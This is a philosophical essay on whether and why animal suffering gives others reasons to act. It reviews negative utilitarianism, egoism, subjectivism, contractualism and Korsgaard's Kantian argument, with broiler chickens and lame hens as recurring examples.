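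Rejecting one of the three assumptions does little to avoid the conclusion. Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea that A could be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, without A being at least as good as C. If people unaffected by a choice made a difference to which outcome is better, the value of having a child might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He finds it more plausible that some populations are not comparable, but even then the two premises imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion, it is small compared with one estimate of how many people may live in the future, 10 billion billion billion.

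Rejecting the first premise usually means accepting that ten billion lives of constant agony could be better than a sufficiently large number of lives that are almost worth living. Many philosophers find this repugnant, though some can't see why. One could instead say that neither population is better and that they are not equally good. Mogensen shows that even then, given the rest of the argument, it would not be *worse* for all sentient life to end than for it to continue if enough tortured lives lay ahead.

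The remaining option is to reject the second premise and say that some lives are good enough to make up for any number of slightly bad ones. One way to do this is to give each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. We total each score across all lives and compare outcomes by their totals for deep goods, using the other total only to break ties. A single life that scores 1 for deep goods then outweighs any number of lives that score 0 for deep goods and −1 for trivial pleasures and pains.

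This matters for farm animals because there are so many of them. Mogensen cites the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk, who judged that American broilers have lives worth living. If they are wrong, Mogensen expects the birds' lives to be only slightly bad. Rejecting the second premise would then allow the best human lives to outweigh those of any number of broilers. But experts disagree about how good or bad these lives are. Knutsson (2019) reports in *The world destruction argument* that Norwood gave broilers a score of 3 on a scale from −10 to 10, while the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them −8. If Shields is right, rejecting the second premise would not be enough to show that good human lives outweigh the broilers' lives.

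### Destroying the world

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought using it would be plainly wicked. He added that, on the same principle, painless murder would benefit the victim.

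Popper replied that he had never meant "minimise suffering" as a complete test of right action. He had listed it alongside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart had anticipated this reply and argued that anyone who took the suffering principle seriously would let it override the others. But someone who puts suffering first can still hold that killing people without their consent is wrong, however much suffering it prevents. Mayerfeld and Wolf both give suffering priority but accept limits of this kind. Such a limit forbids the ruler to do the killing, but it does not show that a world with people in it is better than an empty one. On the strict formula, a populated world can never be better than an empty one, and is equally good only if nobody in it suffers.

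Some negative utilitarians aim to minimise frustrated preferences, and they can say that the weapon would frustrate almost everyone's wish to go on living. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist answer that if the world carried on, people would have many more frustrated preferences over the centuries, so using the weapon would still be the lesser evil.

Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism fares no better against objections like Smart's. In one example, someone could kill the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering and replace them with slightly happier beings. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, because total happiness would rise. Negative utilitarianism does not require it, because there is no suffering to remove.

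A forum post by nathanhb, *Against Suffering-Minimization* (January 2026), revived Smart's objection, and a commenter cited Knutsson's paper in reply. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that Knutsson doesn't try to show that negative utilitarians would spare the world. Mathers thought they would probably have to destroy it in more cases than traditional utilitarians would, including a near-utopia where the risk of extreme suffering is tiny and everyone knows of it but wants to live. He also noted that versions of negative utilitarianism that give happiness some weight share the problem about replacement. Knutsson's argument is therefore a good answer to a traditional utilitarian, but not to someone who thinks both theories are wrong about killing.

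### Pinpricks and trade-offs

Ord's version of the pinprick objection doesn't involve killing. In a world of love and joy, someone pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and finds the scent well worth the pain. Lexical negative utilitarianism implies that we should reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick. Ord calls this "devastatingly callous" because the change would make everyone far worse off, including the person spared the prick.

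Vinding replies that words like "reduce" make us imagine people grieving for what they have lost, but in the example nobody minds. He suggests starting with an empty world and choosing which population to create. It is then less obvious that we should prefer bliss with a pinprick to a calm life in which nobody lacks anything. He adds that the moment of pain is a real victim, and that pleasure at some other moment may not compensate it. The change of starting point weakens Ord's example. The claim about moments is harder to accept, because the person who smelled the rose feels both the pain and the pleasure, and she judges the pleasure worth the pain.

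Ord argues against the lexical threshold view by imagining a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If no step makes the pain infinitely less bad, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a much larger amount must outweigh agony. Vinding objects that Ord assumes we can measure all value with ordinary numbers and add it up, which people who hold the threshold view deny. But the problem arises even without such numbers, because if many cases of a slightly milder pain are always worse than one case of the pain above it, enough pinpricks must be worse than agony. Vinding's better answer is that this claim about milder pains fails somewhere in the series, but not at a sharp line. Anyone who finds that unsatisfying also has a reason to reject Mogensen's first premise, since a similar series connects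 tortured lives with slightly bad ones.

Ord also argues that the weighted view forbids trades that benefit everyone. Suppose each person wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If *k* is 3, the trade counts as a loss of 5, although everyone judges that it makes their own life better. Vinding replies that the extra weight can also apply within a person's life. If suffering reduces well-being more than equally intense happiness adds to it, a trade that really improves someone's life is not morally bad. This removes the inconsistency, but the weighted view then implies that people who gladly make such trades are sometimes wrong about their own good.

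Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, accepts that many of the usual counterexamples to the view have equivalents for classical utilitarianism, and looks for one that doesn't. The paper compares two outcomes. In the first, everybody has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so strict negative utilitarianism favours the second. Gustafsson argues that the first is better for everyone, is more equal and contains less torture.

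In *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Vinding answers that a lexical threshold avoids this result, because no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. He also gives a parallel case against classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone feels nothing for a century and then has one tiny pain. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has tiny pains and pleasures that cancel out, plus two extra tiny pleasures. With enough people, classical utilitarianism favours the outcome with torture. Gustafsson replies that if the pleasures are as intense as the pains, most people would be better off in that outcome. That may be true, but the others' tiny pleasures do not help the tortured person, whose suffering they are supposed to outweigh.

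Gustafsson also argues against lexical thresholds by comparing two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person has the briefest, mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. A sharp threshold implies that the second outcome is better. Vinding suggests putting the line between discomfort and real pain, or holding that there is no sharp line. Under the first suggestion, the century would be one of mild discomfort, but everyone would still lose their bliss to spare one person a brief pain. The second is more convincing, but the threshold view then gives little guidance on pains near the line, where a farmer or a vet might most want it.

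### Suffering as a signal

nathanhb's post also argues that suffering should not be a final target at all. On this account, suffering is how it feels when something valuable is at risk, and a creature can't have the capacity for what we value without the capacity to suffer. nathanhb therefore gives more weight to creatures with richer inner lives. A chimpanzee with friends and memories has more to lose than a shrimp, so improving the lives of shrimps is probably a lower priority than preventing human extinction.

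Clara Torres Latorre answered that someone can reject minimising suffering as the only goal and still think stunning shrimps before slaughter is worthwhile, because so many may suffer. nathanhb agreed that such work could have value but thought other causes were more important. Another commenter, Raph, objected that the post had confused a claim about which outcomes are better with one about what we ought to do. nathanhb conceded this too, but maintained that a rich universe with some suffering is better than an empty one without any.

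People can agree with nathanhb about the two universes, as many will, and still think that suffering is bad in itself and not only as a sign of something else. Relieving a dying patient's pain with morphine is a benefit, even though it can't save the life and friendships that the illness threatens. A creature can also suffer badly without a rich inner life, and a calf that can't tell that its pain will end may suffer more for that reason.

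## The view that suffering matters only to the one who suffers

People who put suffering first assume, as Nagel does, that one creature's suffering gives others a reason to act. Three different views lead people to reject this assumption, at least for animals. Rational egoists think that each individual's only basic reason is to promote their own good. Subjectivists think that nothing matters unless someone cares about it, so a hen's pain gives me a reason to act only if I care about hens. Contractualists think that moral claims arise among those who can make agreements, and hens can't make any. Someone who says that a hen's pain matters only to the hen might hold any of these views, which have very different implications for human strangers and infants.

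### Sidgwick and the egoist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism (2021) distinguishes rational egoism from psychological egoism, the claim that each person's only ultimate aim is in fact their own welfare. The psychological claim makes rational egoism easy to accept, because if nobody can act for anyone else's sake, there is no point in saying that they should. Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), doubts that anyone would accept egoism without first accepting the psychological claim, and thinks that ambiguities of language have misled the philosophers who accept that claim. A worker who stays late to treat lame birds may feel glad afterwards, but that doesn't show she did it to feel glad.

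Sidgwick was not an egoist, but he gave egoists a better argument. He thought it contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Each person is concerned with how their own life goes in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. Sidgwick could not see how to prove that this distinction should not also be fundamental in deciding what it is rational for a person to aim at. His argument does not rely on the privacy of pain. On Monday, a man feels neither the toothache he will have on Friday nor a hen's pain, but only the toothache will ever be his.

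Sidgwick thought one could argue an egoist out of his position only if the egoist claimed that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. He implies this if he says, for example, that nature designed him to seek his own happiness. One can then reply that his happiness can't be a more important part of the good than anyone else's equal happiness. If he claims only that he himself should ultimately aim at his own happiness, Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of it. A utilitarian can still point out that treating others well often makes the egoist happier, but that recommends kindness only as a means to his own happiness.

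Sidgwick found it self-evident that we should aim at the good of all, but he also thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. He found no proof in experience that duty and self-interest always coincide. A God who rewarded duty would make them coincide, and Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* by asking whether our need for them to coincide is a good enough reason to believe that they do.

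Duty and self-interest are even less likely to coincide when the victim is a chicken. People can return a kindness, take revenge or ruin someone's reputation, but a lame broiler can't. On the egoist's view, the farmer has a reason to treat it only if its lameness costs him money, might get him into trouble or upsets him. On the same view, he has no reason to help a human stranger whose pain will never affect him, or even his own baby if its suffering would make no difference to his life. Egoism therefore can't justify caring about people for their own sake while ignoring chickens.

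Most people who care more about their own families are not egoists. Broad describes the ordinary view as "self-referential altruism". On this view, our obligations to help are strongest towards our parents, our children and people who have made sacrifices for us, and weakest, though they still exist, towards those related to us only as "fellow sentient beings".

Sidgwick also asked why an egoist should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. Hume had argued that the lasting self is a fiction and that a person is only a series of experiences. If so, Sidgwick asked, why should one part of the series be more concerned with another part than with a different series? He didn't press the point, because by common sense no one needs a reason to look after their own interests. But the egoist still has to explain why all of his own future matters to him now when nobody else's does.

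### Moore's objection

G. E. Moore argued in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that egoism contradicts itself. When I call a pleasure "my own good", he says, the pleasure can belong to me but its goodness can't. If it isn't good that I have the pleasure, I have no reason to pursue it. If it is good, everyone else has as much reason to want me to have it as I do. An egoist who says that each person's happiness is the only thing worth pursuing is therefore saying of millions of different things that each is the sole good. Moore added that God could not resolve the contradiction for Sidgwick, since no change in the facts can remove a contradiction.

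If Moore were right, the badness of a hen's pain would give everyone a reason to want it to stop, and anyone who denied this would be contradicting themselves. Nagel makes the weaker claim that denying this is unreasonable.

Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, gives egoists two possible answers. They can avoid the word "good" and say that each person ought to pursue their own happiness. It doesn't follow that you ought to pursue mine, just as two chess players can each have a reason to win without either having a reason to help the other. Or egoists can keep the phrase "my good" and deny that my good gives other people reasons. Shaver cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie among those who have treated "my good" as a separate concept, linked only to reasons for me.

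Broad's egoist can admit that other people's pleasures are as good as his own. He denies only that he has a duty to produce good experiences regardless of who will have them. On this view, there are as many ultimate ends as there are people. The view is self-consistent, though it conflicts with Sidgwick's principle that a rational being ought to aim at good in general. Broad objects that Moore simply assumed there must be one state of affairs at which everyone ought to aim.

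It is hard to see how Moore could reply without repeating that assumption. But consistency is not much of a reason to accept a view, since, as Broad points out, it would be just as consistent to hold that each person ought to promote everybody's good except their own.

Shaver thinks a different argument did more to make philosophers lose interest in egoism after Sidgwick. According to this argument, which he calls the "grounds objection", egoists give the wrong reasons for acting even when they recommend the right acts. In Shaver's view, the philosopher A. C. Ewing put it best. Ewing argued that even if hurting others was never in our own interest, that would not be the main reason it is wrong. He thought we can see that needlessly and intentionally hurting someone else is wrong as clearly as we can see that our own pleasure is good.

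Suppose a worker is about to kick a lame bird for fun and would feel wretched about it tomorrow. The egoist can tell him not to, but only because of the remorse he would feel. Surely the bird's pain is reason enough. A committed egoist will reply that it doesn't seem so to him, and nothing in Ewing's argument forces him to change his mind. But the positive case for egoism also rests on how things seem. According to Shaver, Sidgwick's case for it was that he and many others found it plausible. Ewing's claim about hurting others is at least as plausible as egoism.

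### Nothing matters unless someone cares

Hume rejected the assumption, shared by egoists and Sidgwick, that we can work out what to aim at by reasoning alone. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that we can learn by reasoning how to get what we want, but that reasoning can't by itself make us want anything. A farmer can work out that carprofen will help a lame bird, but reasoning alone can't show him that he should want to help it. Hume therefore held that it is not contrary to reason for someone to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or his own lesser good to his greater. On this view, a man who doesn't care about next year's toothache isn't irrational either, so Hume's argument doesn't support egoism.

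Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no objective values. He thought that moral codes vary because people grow up in different ways of life, not because some people perceive moral facts better than others. He also thought that objective values would be very strange, since merely knowing about one would have to give you a reason to pursue it, whatever you wanted. The hen has an injured leg, activity in her nerves, an unpleasant experience and a wish to be rid of it. Someone who agrees with Mackie will doubt that there is also a fact that a stranger on another continent ought to do something about it, whether or not he cares.

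Nagel avoids part of this objection by explaining impersonal badness in terms of reasons, so he does not need to suppose that pains have an extra, invisible property. A subjectivist can answer that a reason that applies to people whatever they care about is just as strange as such a property.

Subjectivism, like egoism, makes no basic distinction between hens and people. A stranger's pain, or a baby's, gives me a reason only if I care about it or about something it affects. Nearly everyone cares about babies and far fewer people care about hens, so subjectivists will usually treat them differently. But if a man doesn't care that a baby is screaming, a subjectivist has to say that the baby's pain gives him no reason to pick it up. The rest of us care, so we have reason to take the baby away from him, but we can't accuse him of overlooking a reason. Many people find this harder to accept than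 the same conclusion about hens.

Some subjectivists soften this view by appealing to what people would care about if they knew more and thought harder. A man who loves his dog and then spends time with pigs may find that he cares about pigs too. Advocates for animals can use this approach to persuade some people, though not everyone.

Subjectivism is nevertheless compatible with wholehearted concern for animals. People who care about hens want the hens' pain to stop, not just their own distress about it. Carruthers makes the same point about desires in general in *Sympathy and subjectivity*, where he says he wants his children to grow up healthy whether or not he ever learns that they have. A campaigner against cages would probably refuse a pill that would stop her caring about hens, because the hens would still be in their cages.

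The campaigner's principle can even be agent-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing a theory's basic principles with an account of what makes them true. She may think her principles rest only on what she cares about, and still care that pain should stop, no matter whose it is. Mackie himself observed that someone can have strong and quite conventional moral views while believing they are only attitudes. The campaigner can give as much of her life to the hens as anyone who agrees with Nagel. She can also show other people films of the sheds, appeal to things they already care about and vote for a ban. But she can't say that someone who remains indifferent after all this has made a mistake.

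Carruthers also combines doubts about objective value with sympathy for animals. He assumes that we somehow construct moral values from human attitudes, human reason or both. He favours a theory of consciousness on which an experience feels like something only if the creature can have thoughts about it. Since most animals probably can't, their pains would not feel like anything. In his 1992 book *The Animals Issue*, he tentatively concluded that sympathy for them would then be inappropriate, but by the time of this paper he was no longer sure.

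Carruthers argues that pain harms us because it frustrates our desire to be rid of it, and not because of how it feels. On this account, pain doesn't harm a masochist who welcomes it for its own sake, or a patient on morphine who still feels it but doesn't care. An animal can have a frustrated desire without reflecting on it, for example if it wants to drink and believes that it isn't drinking. In a later paper, *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), Carruthers sets this account aside and argues that animals could also have pain and grief, and deserve sympathy for them, even if those states did not feel like anything.

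It is hard to pity a creature whose pain doesn't feel like anything, and readers who can't may prefer to reject his theory of consciousness. Most people who think that hens feel pain don't need his argument. But he shows that one can think sympathy for a lame bird is appropriate while assuming very little about value or animals' minds.

### Carruthers and the contract

Contractualists think of morality as the rules that rational agents would agree on for living together. In the version that Carruthers takes from John Rawls, the agents choose rules to protect their own interests without knowing what social position or particular desires they will have. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the rules are those that nobody who wanted to reach an unforced agreement could reasonably reject. On either version, a stranger's suffering gives me a moral reason to help him even if I don't care about him and gain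 nothing by helping. Contractualism therefore supports the claim that suffering matters only to the sufferer in the case of creatures that the agreement leaves out, but not in general.

Carruthers thinks morality leaves out animals. In *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, a chapter of his 1992 book, he argues that relevance depends on one's point of view. If two friends are watching tennis and one has bet on the result, it matters to her who wins, but it may not matter to the other, who just likes good tennis. Singer says that intelligence and species are morally irrelevant. Carruthers agrees that they are irrelevant to an impartial observer who sympathises equally with everyone, but thinks only utilitarians have to adopt that point of view. For a contractualist, it matters a great deal whether a creature is a rational agent.

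Carruthers accepts many of the examples that people use against speciesism. If chimpanzees learned English, went to university and made human friends, it would be absurd to deny them moral standing, because they would be rational agents. Hens are not rational agents, and agents who choose rules to protect themselves have no need to protect hens. In a later essay, also called *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers concludes that the lives and sufferings of animals "make no direct moral claims on us".

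Babies, like animals, are not rational agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* lists this objection, the argument from marginal cases, as one of two common arguments against views like Carruthers's. Carruthers replies that rational agents should give direct rights to all human beings, because trying to exclude some would put them on a slippery slope towards excluding others, endanger social stability, and undermine people's natural sympathy for human suffering.

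Ewing's objection to egoism seems to apply here too. On Carruthers's account, we protect babies because leaving them out would be dangerous for the rest of us, which is not why most people think it is wrong to hurt a baby. Carruthers can answer that this danger is only the reason for adopting the rule, and that once the rule is in place, the baby has a right of its own and its pain is a reason to help it.

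That is a good answer, but it means that a creature can have direct rights without being a rational agent. Rational agents could therefore give hens such rights too, if they had enough reason to. Critics have argued that Carruthers's reasons for including all humans also apply to animals. He could reply that the line between humans and animals is clear, so there is no slippery slope, and that societies slaughter animals in enormous numbers without falling apart. But then hens are excluded partly because of how people happen to feel about them. If enough people came to feel about battery hens as they do about babies, social stability would be a reason to protect the hens as well.

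Carruthers allows that people can wrong animals indirectly, by upsetting animal lovers or by showing a bad character. A worker who kicks a lame bird when nobody is watching upsets no one, but he shows that he is cruel. Carruthers describes such criticism as "indirect and culturally local". It applies more easily to the man who kicks the bird than to ordinary farming, where most people are only earning a living or buying dinner. One could reply that ignoring severe pain for a slightly nicer meal is also callous, but if the bird's pain does not itself give other people a reason to care, it is not obvious why indifference to it should be a fault. Carruthers's best explanation is that people who are callous towards animals tend to be callous towards people. On that explanation, the criticism fails for anyone who is callous only towards animals.

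Hume made room for kindness to animals in a different way. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us fear their anger. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and he added that this is plainly our situation with animals. Carruthers would say that we do owe the imaginary creatures justice, since they are rational agents. But he suggests in *Sympathy and subjectivity* that a contractualism like Scanlon's can give sympathy a central place in beneficence, as distinct from justice. On such a view, a kind person would give a lame hen a painkiller even though the hen has no right to it.

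### The missing premise

The same disagreements come up in online arguments about eating meat. In one, a vegetarian argued that it is wrong to cause other people needless pain, and that animals are so similar to us neurologically that we can't be sure killing them doesn't cause the same pain. A critic replied that the conclusion follows only with the further premise that it is wrong to cause animals pain. The vegetarian was trying to do without that premise because they saw no good reason to distinguish between humans and animals when it comes to causing pain.

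The critic was right that the argument has a gap, but we could fill it with a different premise, that hurting people is wrong because of how the pain feels to them. If that is true, causing a pig the same pain is also wrong. A contractualist agrees that hurting people is wrong, but for a different reason. For a subjectivist, whether the premise holds depends on whether the reader cares about pain or only about people. An egoist thinks hurting people is wrong only if it is bad for him.

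Another critic objected that it is circular to say we should care about suffering because suffering is bad. The vegetarian was surprised that some people apparently needed persuading to care about anyone but themselves. The critic replied that he was not defending selfishness. He doubted that anyone should simply maximise pleasure minus pain, even their own, and gave the example of rites of passage that do more good the more people suffer in them. One can accept this and still think that suffering is bad in itself, and a broiler chicken gets no such benefit from a painful leg. The charge of circularity is partly fair, since Nagel admits that he has nothing more certain to argue from, but an egoist would have the same difficulty explaining why his own happiness matters.

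*Why Eat Less Meat?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, avoids the problem by addressing only people who already care about suffering, and argues that they should care about animals' suffering too. A commenter who largely agreed pointed out that some members think suffering is bad only in a creature with some higher capacity, such as abstract thought, a concept of itself or memories that form a story. This requirement would exclude most farm animals, but also newborn babies.

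The same commenter thought the essay had left out the best argument for vegetarianism, which is that we are unsure whether suffering matters and whether animals suffer, and giving up meat is a sensible response to both doubts. An egoist or a contractualist who admits he might be wrong should give this argument some weight. Subjectivists can't be unsure in quite the same way, because they think what matters to them depends on what they care about, but they can be unsure what they would care about after spending a day in a broiler shed.

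## The view that all value is value for someone, yet binds others

Korsgaard agrees with the egoist that a lame hen's pain is bad for the hen, and that nothing is bad without being bad for some creature. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she rejects the egoist's conclusion that the pain therefore gives nobody else a reason to help. She argues that people who pursue their own good must, to be consistent, treat the hen's good as something that matters to everyone.

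Korsgaard builds on Immanuel Kant, who held that rational beings are "ends in themselves", meaning that their good matters for their own sake. Kant didn't think this was true of animals. He thought we owe it to ourselves to be kind to them, because cruelty to animals makes us worse at sympathising with people. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard answers that if animals are enough like us for us to be cruel to them, then cruelty to them is wrong for the same reasons as cruelty to people.

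### Tethered value

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard describes value as "tethered" to creatures, meaning people and other animals. Nothing can be important without being important to some creature, or good without being good for some creature. Yet something that is good for one creature can be worth bringing about from everyone's point of view, which is all Korsgaard means by "absolutely good". Her view therefore allows that some things simply matter, and not only to me or to you.

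Suppose a worker gives a lame hen the painkiller carprofen. The relief is good for the hen. It is also absolutely good if its being good for her gives everyone who can think about the matter reason to agree that she should have it. Korsgaard can't establish this by saying that it is simply good when creatures get what is good for them, because she rejects untethered value, meaning value that isn't value for anyone. She has to show that the hen's relief is also in some way good from other people's points of view.

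Korsgaard also has an account of why anything is good at all. A whetstone is good for a knife because it helps the knife cut, and rain is good for a plant because it helps the plant stay alive, but neither the knife nor the plant minds what happens to it. An animal stays alive partly by finding some things attractive and others unpleasant, so it comes to want and pursue what is good for it. She thinks the kind of good that matters morally came into the world with animals like this. Sponges, which biologists class as animals, probably don't have a good in this sense.

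### From my good to the hen's

The central argument of *Fellow Creatures* has five steps:

1. Whatever is important is important to some creature, and whatever is good is good for some creature.
2. When I choose to pursue something that is good for me, I treat it as absolutely good, and so as something that others have reason to respect.
3. I know of no values that exist apart from creatures, so my only ground for treating it this way is that I am a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
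4. Hens and other sentient animals are also creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
5. So I must treat what is good for them as absolutely good too.

Step 2 comes from Kant. When I take an aspirin, I think my headache justifies taking it, rather than just feeling an urge to swallow it. Korsgaard infers that I expect other people not to take the aspirin away without an important reason, and even to help me if I need it. They don't have to care about my headache as much as I do. Korsgaard adds in *On the Value of People and Animals* that I can claim this respect only if I pursue my good in ways that are compatible with the good of others. If the argument works for hens, a farmer can't expect everyone to respect his pursuing a profit that depends on leaving birds in pain.

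Kant would have rejected step 3. He thought I can make claims on others because I can reason and so take part in making moral laws. Korsgaard agrees that only rational beings can make moral laws, but thinks those laws can also protect beings who can't make them. Food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for us as animals, and we expect others to respect our pursuit of them. Her argument also applies to Carruthers's contract. If the agents who make the contract want protection partly because they can be hurt, it seems arbitrary to refuse protection to other creatures that can be hurt.

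Korsgaard thinks a baby is a rational being at an early stage of life, not a different kind of being that lacks reason. So she doesn't argue, as Bentham and Singer do, that animals must count because babies do. Her case for animals therefore depends heavily on step 3.

### Where the argument is weakest

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, objects to step 2. When I act for a good reason, I may think others can see why my action makes sense for anyone "in shoes like mine", but they can see this without having any reason to want me to succeed. He imagines taking someone's poorly guarded possessions while knowing that the owner would like to take his. Each can understand the other's plan without wanting to help. Egoists can give Moore a similar answer. Godfrey-Smith thinks modern farming should change a great deal, but he doubts that the nature of rational choice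 can compel anyone to agree.

He seems right that someone could act rationally without making any claims on other people, but hardly anyone lives like that. If a stranger stamps on my foot, I think the stranger had a reason not to, as well as thinking that avoiding pain makes sense for a person in my position. A complete egoist could give up this attitude, but anyone who keeps it has to explain why my pain gives the stranger a reason and a hen's pain doesn't.

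Perhaps I treat my good as important because it is *mine*. That may be why I pursue it, but it gives the stranger no reason to respect it, because it isn't his. A Kantian could say that my good has a special status because I can make claims on others and a hen can't. This is consistent, but my complaint about the stranger seems to have much more to do with the pain in my foot than with my ability to make claims.

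Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, doubts that rational people always have to think of their aims as good. He says he could regard eating a cake as bad, eat it anyway and be no less rational. He also gives the traditional Kantian a reply to step 3. Most of us do value ourselves as creatures that feel, but Korsgaard needs to show that we *must*. A person could value food, comfort and freedom from pain only because they keep her fit to reason. The value of sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but Birch points out that many rational people, including Kant, have seen no good in it.

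In earlier lectures, Korsgaard used an example that makes this reply hard to accept. You are about to lose your ability to reason, and you can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. She thinks that anyone who said the torture didn't matter would be lying or deceiving themselves. A critic could answer that people care what happens to their own corpses without thinking that corpses in general matter. But a corpse feels nothing, and the obvious reason to dread the torture is how it would feel. The example suggests that few of us value freedom from pain merely as an aid to reasoning, though it doesn't prove that indifference would be irrational, which is what Birch asks for.

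Nagel found the step from people to animals "completely convincing" when he reviewed *Fellow Creatures* for The New York Review of Books in 2019. But he thought people could still resist Korsgaard's conclusion by denying that anything is absolutely good and basing morality on rules that serve a community's interests, together with whatever sympathy people feel for animals. Korsgaard points out that, on this view, rational beings who had nothing to fear from us and felt no sympathy for us could enslave us or experiment on us without doing anything wrong. Hume had imagined a similar case in which we were the stronger side. Nagel notes that some people may be willing to accept the consequence Korsgaard describes.

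So the argument probably won't convert a determined egoist. It is more likely to persuade people who already think that their own pain gives strangers a reason to act. Nagel reached a similar conclusion about pain by a different argument, and Korsgaard had criticised his account of shared reasons in earlier work. Both think that everyone has reason to want the lame hen's pain to stop, but Korsgaard's explanation starts from what is good or bad for the hen.

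### Whether people matter more than hens

Korsgaard argues that if all importance is importance to someone, there is no neutral position from which to rank the importance of people and hens. People generally matter more to themselves than hens do to them, but a hen's life matters more to her than a stranger's life does. This challenges the common view that a hen's pain matters but people matter more. Korsgaard isn't saying that hens and people are equally important, since that would also be a ranking.

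The philosopher Linda Zagzebski once asked Korsgaard whether it would make a difference if human beings mattered more to God. Korsgaard thought this would not, by itself, make us more important absolutely. She says the claim of human superiority makes "almost" no sense. She includes "almost" because the claim could be true in one way, if human good mattered more than animals' good even from the animals' own points of view. Bernstein, in a review of *Fellow Creatures*, asks whether anyone could seriously defend the idea that human good is part of a mountain goat's good.

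Someone might object that nearly all of us would save a person from a fire before a hen. Korsgaard replies that we may sometimes favour those who are important to us, as we favour our families, without thinking they are more important absolutely. She also thinks some things can be worse for a creature whose experiences and aims are more closely connected over time, so the fire might do more harm to the person than to the hen. But she doesn't think a hen's life is worse because it contains no music or science, since those things aren't good for a creature that can't appreciate them.

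Nagel's review considers whether people may give extra weight to human interests out of solidarity with their own kind, for instance when rats are spreading plague. Even if they may, he thinks such solidarity falls far short of justifying routinely killing animals for the pleasure of eating them.

### Creatures as containers

Korsgaard agrees with utilitarians such as Singer that animals count morally, but she thinks they give the wrong explanation. As she describes their view, pleasure is good and pain is bad, and a hen matters because it can feel both. Korsgaard thinks the hen's pain matters because it matters to the hen. Harvard Medical School's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* makes the same contrast with a dog: Kantians think the dog matters for its own sake, whereas utilitarians think the dog's pain does.

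The philosopher Tom Regan said that utilitarians see creatures as "receptacles". In an interview with Erich, a contributor to LessWrong, Korsgaard said that for utilitarians people and animals are "just the place where the valuable things happen". If that were right, no value would be lost when a farmer painlessly killed a happy hen and replaced her with an equally happy one. Some utilitarians say that killing people is different because people want to go on living. Korsgaard answers that their replacements would want to go on living too, so the same reasoning would allow us to replace people.

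In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Chappell argues that the charge applies only to a crude kind of utilitarian. Suppose Bob is in agony. A crude utilitarian wants to relieve his pain because that would reduce the amount of pain in the world, while a better one wants to relieve it because it is bad for Bob. If they both came to believe that some pain was good for him, the crude utilitarian would still want to get rid of it, but the other would no longer see it as bad in itself. Utilitarians can therefore agree with Korsgaard that pain matters because of the creature who has it.

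Chappell also considers the worry that utilitarians treat individuals as interchangeable. In one example, Connie has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. Total happiness will be the same whichever one she saves, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks her indifference is a deep moral mistake, which she makes because she wants only the largest total. A utilitarian could instead care about each victim separately. She would then feel torn and would regret the death of the person she didn't save, whereas nobody has to regret spending $5 to make $10.

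Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's objection that nobody could value total well-being for its own sake and individuals' well-being only as a means to it, because the total is nothing but the individuals' well-being. An example from Chappell's earlier paper suggests an answer. If Chappell could have an equally pleasant massage on either foot, he wouldn't care which, because he wants the pleasure and has no separate concern for each foot. A farmer could likewise care about his hens' total well-being and have no separate concern for each hen.

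Chappell has a good answer to the charge that utilitarians can't care about individuals. But his utilitarian acts exactly as Connie does, only with more regret, and that regret doesn't help the hen who loses out. Chappell accepts that people can still object to what utilitarianism requires. He denies only that weighing one individual's good against another's treats either as a mere means.

Chappell's answer is less convincing about replacing farm animals. He suggests that utilitarians can count a death as bad when it cuts short someone's plans and projects, but hens probably have none. The replacement hen also doesn't exist yet, so nobody can want her to live for her own sake. Chappell suggests that we can want possible people to exist "for the sake of the world, perhaps", but on Korsgaard's view nothing can be good for the world, because it isn't a creature.

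### What can matter to an animal

The philosopher Bernard Rollin also bases our duties to animals on what matters to them. In *Animal Pain*, Rollin (2011) holds that we owe a duty directly to a creature if what we do to it matters to it. For example, someone who has finished a job may throw away his own hammer but not the carpenter, because only the carpenter cares how he is treated. Rollin takes this principle as his starting point. An egoist would ask why what matters to the carpenter should matter to anyone else, and Korsgaard tries to answer that question.

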